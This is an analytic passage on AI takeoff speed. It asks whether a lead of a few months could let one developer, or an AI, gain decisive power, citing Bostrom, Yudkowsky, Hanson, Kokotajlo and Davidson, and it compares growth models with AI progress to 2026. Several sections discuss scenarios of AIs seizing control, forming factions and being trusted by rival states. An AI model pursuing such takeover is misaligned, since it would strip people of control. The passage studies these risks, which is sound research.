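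Davidson listed the need for a new kind of algorithm among the reasons to expect a slow takeoff, because researchers would have to wait for someone to invent it. The wait would delay AGI, but it could also make takeoff more sudden once the algorithm was invented, because computing power would have kept growing in the meantime. His model does not cover the wait or what would follow.

### The uranium analogy

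Yudkowsky explained k using a nuclear reactor, an analogy that can make a sudden takeoff seem intuitive. According to this argument, if AI has a similar threshold, crossing it could turn slow progress into an explosion almost at once.

The arithmetic of the first reactor doesn't support this. With a return k on each generation of neutrons, and generations that last a time T, the neutron level doubles in

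T · ln 2 / ln k

At k = 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, or roughly two minutes at an average of about a tenth of a second each. If k had been 0.9994, the level would have halved roughly every two minutes, and at k = 1 it would have stayed constant. The long-run outcome switches from decay to growth as k passes one, but the growth rate rises smoothly through zero.

For AI, the same k could produce very different speeds, depending on how long each round of improvement took. If a round took a second, ability would double in about 19 minutes. If it took a day, doubling would take a little over three years, and if it took a month, almost a century. Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't determine the speed of takeoff.

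Reactors do have a point where the pace changes abruptly, slightly above the threshold. Below a k of about 1.0065, the reaction depends on the small fraction of neutrons that emerge late, which slows it down. Above that value, the immediate neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, in generations that last about a ten-thousandth of a second. At k = 1.01, the reaction rate would double about 50 times a second, several thousand times as fast as in the first reactor, although k is less than 1% higher.

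This is a more useful comparison for AI. People and chip factories correspond to the late neutrons, because each round of improvement has to wait for them. If AI reached a point where it could keep improving without either, a small change in ability could shorten a round from months to days or hours. Even then, AI's abilities would not jump, just as the neutron level in a reactor never jumps. The reactor comparison can't show whether such a point exists. That depends on how much progress AI research can make on existing chips, which is the disputed question about compute bottlenecks.

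## Could one developer still gain decisive power in a continuous takeoff?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both thought a fast takeoff could let one project, or one AI, get far ahead of all the others. Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. A continuous takeoff doesn't rule out such a lead, because a small head start can become a large one without a sudden jump in ability if progress is fast enough.

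### From a head start to domination

Bostrom compares how long a takeoff lasts with how far apart the leading projects are. If takeoff lasts a week and the second-best project is six months behind, the leader has a superintelligence before anyone else's takeoff has begun. If takeoff lasts 20 years, the same rival goes through nearly all of it alongside the leader. A takeoff that lasts months or a few years could produce either outcome.

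Bostrom thought a slower takeoff could still produce a single winner. According to a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence* on the blog Productivity Readers, he expected exponential growth once a system did most of the work of improving itself, which would widen the leader's advantage. A machine that became superintelligent only months before its rivals might have time to stop them and establish a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

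*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* argues that a self-improving AI pulls away from everyone else only if working on itself is the fastest way to improve. If it could improve faster by trading, its progress would depend on the wider economy. In the post's model, an AI designs its own software but has to buy its hardware. If the two matter equally, the AI spends half its effort earning money for hardware, and this share stays the same even as hardware gets cheaper. It can still pull ahead if it keeps its algorithms secret, but if it licenses them, others can build an equally good AI.

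### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson disputed the idea of a single winner in a 2008 blog exchange with Yudkowsky, which appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He imagined a company called UberTool that builds tools for improving its own tools. It keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

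The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to create rapidly improving sets of tools. In 1968, his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

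Engelbart's example is good evidence against a small human team taking over the world, but weaker evidence about AI, because his computers helped with research that people still had to do. Yudkowsky thought human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't because of a difference in how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would gain more from their earlier successes than human teams do.

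Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on most of the factors that affect the gap between competitors. The gap tends to be wide if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be narrow if competitors buy from one another, share standards or can easily learn what the others are doing. Hanson noted that one form of life seems to have eliminated every other, whereas the gains from farming and industry were much more widely shared. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later transitions, and expected this to continue.

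In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky distinguished a local intelligence explosion, which happens inside one project, from a distributed one, which happens across many projects that trade with and copy one another. Even if knowledge brings increasing returns, the leading country doesn't keep moving further ahead, because knowledge crosses borders. Human ancestors, however, left chimpanzees behind because their useful genes never spread to chimpanzees. High returns on cognitive reinvestment therefore don't guarantee a single winner, since a whole population of AIs could improve explosively together. Whether one developer could gain decisive power depends on how easily improvements in AI spread to other projects.

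### What six months is worth

If two developers follow the same exponential curve, and one is a time L behind the other, the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by a factor of

2^(L/D)

where D is the doubling time. For a lead of six months:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

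None of these cases contains a jump. Davidson's model suggests an advantage between the extremes. At the pace he expected after investors "wake up", a six-month lead would give a developer about 2.2 times as much effective compute as its rival. If help from AI makes progress 2.5 times as fast, the same lead would give it about 7.5 times as much.

If growth is hyperbolic, a constant six-month lead gives the leader a growing advantage. With a feedback exponent B of one, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1 + L/T, where L is the length of the lead and T is the time left until the leader's curve reaches infinity. Five years before that date, the leader is only 10% ahead. The factor rises to 1.5 one year before and to seven one month before.

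The example leaves out most of what could help a rival catch up. If rivals copy each advance within two months, the lead shrinks to two months, which is a fourfold advantage when capability doubles monthly. Someone who steals the leader's software could catch up almost at once.

Shared suppliers also limit the advantage. If two developers buy chips from the same manufacturer, better chips help both, and the manufacturer can decide how many each gets. A developer with software 64 times as efficient as its rival's but only a tenth of the computing power has a 6.4-fold overall advantage. If the leader's progress slows because it has too few chips for experiments, or because its software is approaching a limit, the followers get closer. The leader may then have only a short time to use its advantage.

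A developer with 64 times the capability also doesn't necessarily have 64 times the power. A decisive strategic advantage depends on what the leader can do with its AI and what everyone else can do to resist.

### One curve for the whole world

The growth models can't show who will be ahead. Roodman's curve for world output could describe a world with one dominant company or a thousand equal ones. Davidson's simulation includes the largest training run in the world but not the second largest.

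In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson lists concentration of power among the reasons to care about takeoff speed. He argues that a faster takeoff gives AI progress less time to spread around the world, so fewer actors matter and one of them is more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The simulation doesn't test this argument.

The models can still help show how much a head start is worth. In Davidson's simplest model, where the speed of progress is inversely proportional to the share of tasks left for people, suppose that takeoff lasts three years and a rival follows the same path six months behind. When the leader's AI can do 100% of cognitive tasks, the rival's can do about 67%. If takeoff lasts 0.8 years, as in the fastest tenth of his simulations, the rival's AI can do only about 37%. This calculation assumes that neither project shares with or steals from the other, which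 is the point in dispute.

### Kokotajlo's argument from the industrial revolution

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual takeoff could leave one project or AI able to take over the world. He accepted Christiano's description of the future as the industrial revolution "but 10x-100x faster", and put the chance of this outcome in that scenario at 30% or more.

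He reasoned that, several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have defeated the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. If history runs 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be equivalent to those 30 years, and at 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months would be enough.

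The usual objection is that no project can innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that it doesn't have to, because it can use everyone's published innovations while hoarding its own. Suppose ten projects each produce ten innovations a year, and nine publish everything. The tenth has access to 100 innovations a year and the others to 90, so hoarding alone gives it an advantage of only 11%. Kokotajlo expected the advantage to grow, because a project with more innovations would also produce new ones faster.

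He also thought leaks and spying would speed up much less than research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build an atomic bomb.

His figures partly undercut his conclusion. He equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the industrial revolution, but a speedup of 10 to 100 times gives only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead equals 30 years only if progress is 60 times as fast, so the argument works only near the upper end of the range. He also compared a single project with a whole country, which has an army, factories and millions of workers.

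A company that keeps its technology secret also gives up sales revenue it could have spent on research, so it has to rely on investors' money. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind had gone for years without making a profit. But if the economy doubled every year, a fixed budget would fall to an eighth of its original share of the economy after three years. A government could tax the growing economy, so it would be better placed than a private company to fund a secret project. Kokotajlo wasn't very confident in the argument, and he claimed only that a gradual takeoff could have a single winner.

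### Factions of AIs

Power is more widely spread in the stories in Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*. People gradually hand over much of the economy to millions of AIs, and no single model gets far enough ahead to seize control. Alexander named the post after Davidson's compute-centric framework and wrote it after talking with Kokotajlo and others involved with the report.

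People can lose power even if no single developer gains decisive power. Alexander compared this to Native American leaders inviting European armies into their own disputes because each side feared losing to a rival that did the same. The United States and China might likewise rely on AIs they didn't fully trust. If the AIs had many different values, some might find it useful to protect everyone's legal rights, including people's, but Kokotajlo gave this kind of outcome only about a 5% chance.

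Millions of AIs could behave like a handful of powerful factions. Kokotajlo expected perhaps three to ten companies to train the largest models, and he expected all the copies of one company's model to have similar values.

Alexander's key assumption was that continuous progress prevents any single model from taking the lead. The arithmetic of a six-month head start shows that continuity alone doesn't guarantee this. Either the leading projects must also stay close together, or progress must not become too fast. Alexander expected the whole conflict to happen within three or four years, so a head start of several months would matter a great deal.

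### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson used a growth model to examine whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage over its rivals just by growing, without attacking anyone. He set aside the possibility that others would attack it first.

If all countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. But if each country's growth is hyperbolic and depends on its own output, the largest grows fastest. With B equal to one, a country that starts half as large as the leader has only doubled in size by the time the leader's output becomes infinite.

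Trade changes this result because the United States produces about 25% of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing everyone else. Davidson thought the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI, and noted that the United States and its allies together already have it. Cutting off trade would be costly at first, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but a fast-growing economy might soon recover.

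Davidson found copying a much stronger objection. Followers can imitate what the leader had to discover, as the Chinese company behind DeepSeek-R1 did with American training techniques. American AIs would also be most useful when combined with workers and factories, most of which are abroad. If the AIs taught German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, the robots would be in Germany. Davidson concluded that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He thought an American-led bloc trying to outgrow authoritarian countries was the most likely to make that effort. He considered it less likely that a single company could outgrow the world, but still "strikingly plausible".

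A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post argued that leaks would nearly stop once AIs replaced the people who knew the secrets, so a head start of months might be enough. Replacing those people could keep algorithms secret, but a foreign company could still buy a robot and take it apart.

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes the same disagreement. One view is that rivals eventually catch up by investing and imitating, and only how quickly they do so is uncertain. The other is that AGI could let the leader entrench its position permanently. The report offers a framework for telling a temporary lead from one that reinforces itself.

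### Turning software into factories

An advantage in software would probably take time to become an advantage in physical production. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) examined a feedback loop in which robots build more and better robots. They expected it to start later than an intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first, because making millions of robots takes years. Before that, AI might raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers.

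Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimated that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. At that rate, a leader six months ahead would have only 1.4 times as many robots as its rival. They also expected the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. With a middle value of three, the doubling time would fall from a year to about three weeks in a little under six years. A rival six months behind would then have about one-eleventh as many robots as the leader. They warned that a fast industrial explosion could give the leading nation a decisive economic and military advantage.

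The leader in AI might not be the leader in robots. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discussed whether authoritarian countries might lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. All of this is speculative. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, discussed his work on industrial explosions in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). The person who shared that conversation on the Effective Altruism Forum thought his analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was.

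Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI itself. It recommends spreading data centers and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Both measures would make it harder for one developer to turn a few months' lead into control over everyone else, but they would have to be in place before the lead became large.

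## How well do the models match AI progress up to 2026?

By 2026, inputs to Davidson's 2023 model had grown faster than he assumed, but the two that matter most, the computation needed for AGI and the effective FLOP gap, were still unknown. Observers can therefore check whether AI is progressing as fast as he expected, but not how much more progress AGI requires.

### Spending on chips

Davidson expected world spending on AI chips to double about every three years after the "wake-up", which came in 2036 in the median simulation. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, he based this rate on recent chip sales, the time it takes to build a chip factory and wartime growth in arms production.

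The surge in investment came about a decade earlier. In 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion, up 77% on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, spending doubles in about 15 months. But capital spending also pays for buildings, power equipment and businesses unrelated to AI, and the figure covers only four companies' plans for one year.

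The growth in computing power itself is a better comparison. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. In Davidson's forecast, spending and computation per dollar each doubled about every three years at first, so computing power grew only 1.6-fold a year. Some of the actual growth came from cheaper chips. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says computing power usually gets about 30% cheaper each year. At that rate, spending must have grown about 2.3-fold a year.

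AI companies pay for much of their computing power with investors' money, so their spending partly reflects what investors expect AI to do later. The early surge therefore doesn't mean that AI could already do 6% of cognitive tasks, Davidson's threshold for the wake-up. GATE allows for this better than Davidson's model does, because its planner invests ahead of AI's abilities.

### Better algorithms

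Davidson called his two-and-a-half-year doubling time for the efficiency of training algorithms conservative, and elsewhere in the same summary he wrote that efficiency was already doubling about once a year. The later estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected are all faster than his input:

| What the estimate covers | Improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's input | 1.3 times | 30 months |
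| Main training run, small models | 1.5 times | 21 months |
| Main training run, largest models | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Main training run, Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | 3 times | 8 months |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 7 months |
| All stages of training, Epoch AI's 2026 estimate | 10 times | 4 months |

The estimates vary so much because nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. Researchers infer it from the improvement that extra computing power doesn't explain, and developers have published little about the size of their training runs since 2024.

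From 2020 to 2026, Davidson's rate gives a fivefold improvement, while tripling every year gives one of about 730-fold. The second figure is larger by just over two orders of magnitude, which is about half of Davidson's best guess for the effective FLOP gap.

Computation in large training runs has also grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Combined with threefold yearly gains from algorithms, effective compute has grown by about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, compared with the 0.7 that Davidson expected just after the wake-up. At 1.1 a year, AI would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in about three and a half years without helping with research, compared with eight years in Davidson's own calculation.

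This calculation multiplies the gains from algorithms by the gains from computing power, which may be wrong. If some algorithms only work well in large training runs, they would bring much less progress on a fixed stock of chips. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability is

C = min(A, T) · T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until developers get more computing power. But developers may have found mostly large-scale algorithms because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for other kinds. The historical record can't easily separate the two explanations.

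### A faster trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of 37 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until early 2024 and by about 15 a year afterward. Using data up to September 2026, it estimated the recent rate at 14 points a year, so progress sped up once and then stayed roughly steady.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributed to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem in many steps before they answer. This new technique made progress faster without causing a sudden leap. The acceleration came roughly a year before Anthropic released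 its coding agent, Claude Code, so AI's help with research probably didn't cause it.

Davidson's threshold for a substantial discontinuity is ten years of progress at once, which would be a jump of about 80 points on the index at the older, slower pace. The index rose by only about 41 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so no single model in that period can have made a jump that large. There could still have been a jump in some ability that the index's benchmarks don't test.

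The closest thing to a jump was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Todd estimates that it made about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Forecasting AI Futures gives a higher figure in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, but warns that the model might be an outlier. Outside estimates of the model's score on Epoch AI's own index are in line with the trend.

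Todd considered four explanations: chance, an unusually large training run, a general improvement at long tasks, and more productive researchers. He found the first two most plausible, partly because Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times as large. A compute-based economic model can easily account for a step like this. Even a fivefold increase in training compute equals a year of growth at Davidson's post-wake-up pace, so progress can look uneven if developers do large training runs only occasionally.

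### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Since 2024, it has doubled every three to four months. Some researchers expect growth to accelerate further, because a system that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months. A commenter on Todd's post replied that being able to finish a multiweek task doesn't make a junior programmer ready to run a large project.

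METR's test has nearly reached the limit of what it can measure. The longest task takes a person about 30 hours, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, so METR could say only that Mythos had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

The length of task that AI completes 80% of the time is shorter and therefore easier to measure. Todd expected about six hours for Mythos if Anthropic's index was right, and called the result a key sign of whether progress was accelerating. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam reported that METR had measured about three hours. That was half what Todd had expected but about three times the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. The scenario *AI 2027* had forecast about 11 hours for July 2026.

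### Jumps on a single test

Scores on some benchmarks rose much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to its creator, the ARC Prize Foundation, the best AI score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 30% in late July and 63% in early September.

This looks like a jump partly because a steadily improving system's score rises slowly while nearly every puzzle is too hard for it, then quickly once many of them come within reach. The odds of success (the solved share divided by the unsolved share) are a better measure of progress. They rose from about 0.005 to 0.43 and then to 1.7, roughly tripling each month in both periods. Three results from different models can't establish a trend, but they are consistent with steady improvement.

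Scores also depend on the software around a model. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, but 99.9% on the same day with context-management tools that OpenAI had designed. Scores may also be higher because a company trained its models on similar problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, so gains like these affect it less, and it stayed close to its trend throughout.

Records of how algorithms improve also show many small steps. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, according to The Decoder. Each improvement therefore sped up training by about 4% on average. This supports Christiano's expectation that large gains come from many small improvements, although contestants working on a small, well-understood model may be unlikely to discover a completely new method.

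### AI's share of the research

Whether the feedback loop has begun depends on the definition. According to METR (2026), some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution AI makes to improving AI, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement or for feedback strong enough to make progress faster than exponential.

The loop has clearly begun, at least in the loosest sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before Claude Code, and each person produces eight times as much code. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic is doing more research.

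InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, covers a paper by Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from several AI companies. The paper cites Anthropic's statement that by August 2026 its systems were completing 26% of its AI research and development with only general direction from people, up from 1% in March. Anthropic used its own models to produce these ratings. Naam pointed out that Anthropic's chart shows no work that AI completed entirely on its own.

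OpenAI's data contain a similar contrast. The company said its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days. But even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Naam estimated that they reached 80% success on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that this length changed little between January and July. He compared it with the four hours that general benchmarks would predict for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 16 times as long.

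Real research is messier than a benchmark, so this is good evidence that benchmarks overstate how much AI can do alone. It is weaker evidence that AI stopped improving, because researchers may give better models harder tasks that would take a person the same amount of time.

The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described. At that rate, a researcher would spend $150,000 over 250 working days. The rise shows that researchers began using AI much more, but it doesn't show how much faster they make discoveries.

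### How much faster research has become

Anthropic's researchers reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive. METR had earlier found that programmers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommends that Anthropic survey more people and ask more detailed questions. Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the true increase in productivity was about 1.6-fold. Todd calculated that this would speed up AI progress by only about 20%, because research also needs computing power. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold increase in productivity would less than double the pace of progress.

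In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith quotes what METR concluded from Anthropic's internal data. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused an acceleration in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

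The two findings are compatible. If progress became 1.5 times as fast and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI's help would have raised the pace by 40%, well short of doubling it. But METR's conclusion relies on an internal index and unpublished data, so outsiders can't check it.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies added no more people or computing power. They describe a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of these three effects, and acceleration sustains itself if that product is above one.

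They estimated two of the responses. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both grown about threefold a year, so they set the returns to research, r, at one. From Epoch AI's data, they estimated that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Given these estimates, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by about 15%.

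The best available figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues considered even the fourfold figure an overestimate.

The answer also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The table applies their formula to several assumptions, with research effort still growing threefold a year:

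| Rise in research productivity over 16 points | Loop strength if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Loop strength if they improve 10-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 1.6 times | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

With Greenblatt's 1.6-fold increase and the lower rate of progress, the loop would have to be about five times as strong to sustain itself. Naam put the shortfall at five- to tenfold. With the highest estimates of both productivity and algorithmic progress, the loop would already sustain itself. That combination is unlikely, since the productivity figure is probably too high and research effort may have grown faster than threefold. Even so, current data can't settle whether the loop sustains itself. METR called the calibration very loose and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

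The loop is also probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues noted that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points therefore probably understates the effect of the latest one.

However, AI's help could be limited. Suppose that training requires two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total cost then falls by slightly less than half, and further gains to that process would reduce it very little. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an AI to a robot that picks only the apples within its reach. In the NanoGPT contest, METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on further improvements, but the models made only small contributions.

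Progress could also accelerate mainly in work that computers can check, such as mathematics and code optimization. In Noahpinion, Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research is similar to mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. If he is right, AI could soon improve similarly at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues thought AI might become excellent at optimizing algorithms while remaining weak at judgment and at learning in new environments. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster without the wider economy accelerating in a similar way.

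### Output

AI had not yet had much measurable effect on economic output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years, or less than 0.3% a year.

Revenue grew much faster. By Todd's count, which leaves out Google's Gemini, the leading AI companies' revenue rose 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Revenue also understates AI's value to users. In experiments, users wanted far more money to give up chatbots than the companies earned from chatbots. But a small industry can grow severalfold without noticeably changing the growth of a $100 trillion world economy.

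In Davidson's median simulation, world output grows by about 8.6% a year five years before AI can do all cognitive work. If the model is taken literally, growth at its usual rate would mean that full automation is more than five years away. This is weak evidence, because the model leaves out delays in putting AI to work. Slow growth also fits Jones's argument about weak links and Yudkowsky's expectation that AI could become dangerous before it transformed the economy.

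### Evidence that would separate the views

Much of what happened by 2026 is compatible with both a continuous and a sudden takeoff:

| Observation | View it supports |
|---|---|
| A steep rise on one benchmark | Neither |
| A faster but steady trend on many benchmarks | Slightly favors continuous |
| AI that writes most of a company's code | Neither |
| Little change in economic growth | Neither |
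| AI that could do a fifth of cognitive tasks for years before it could do them all | Continuous |
| Ten years of progress at once on many kinds of task, without a much larger training run | Sudden |

Smooth progress so far is only modest evidence against a jump, because people who expect one may expect it later. Suppose someone gave a 50% chance to a jump between 2023 and 2043, equally likely at any time in that period. After three and a half years without one, the probability would fall only to about 45%. Someone who expected a jump by 2026 should lower their estimate much more.

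Benchmark trends alone also can't show whether the feedback loop in AI self-improvement sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which each improvement can start to amplify the next before progress visibly accelerates. Progress can also be rapid without this amplification, for instance because companies buy more chips.

Data from inside AI companies would help more. The paper InfoCom reports on calls for companies to disclose how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems are improving and how they divide research spending. Cunningham and colleagues also want experiments that give research teams different amounts of labor and computing power.

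A slowdown in the growth of computing power would provide another test. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, and power or money could also run short. Steady AI progress despite slower growth in chips and research staff would be much stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop than the record so far. If progress slowed too, that would strengthen the case for a compute bottleneck.
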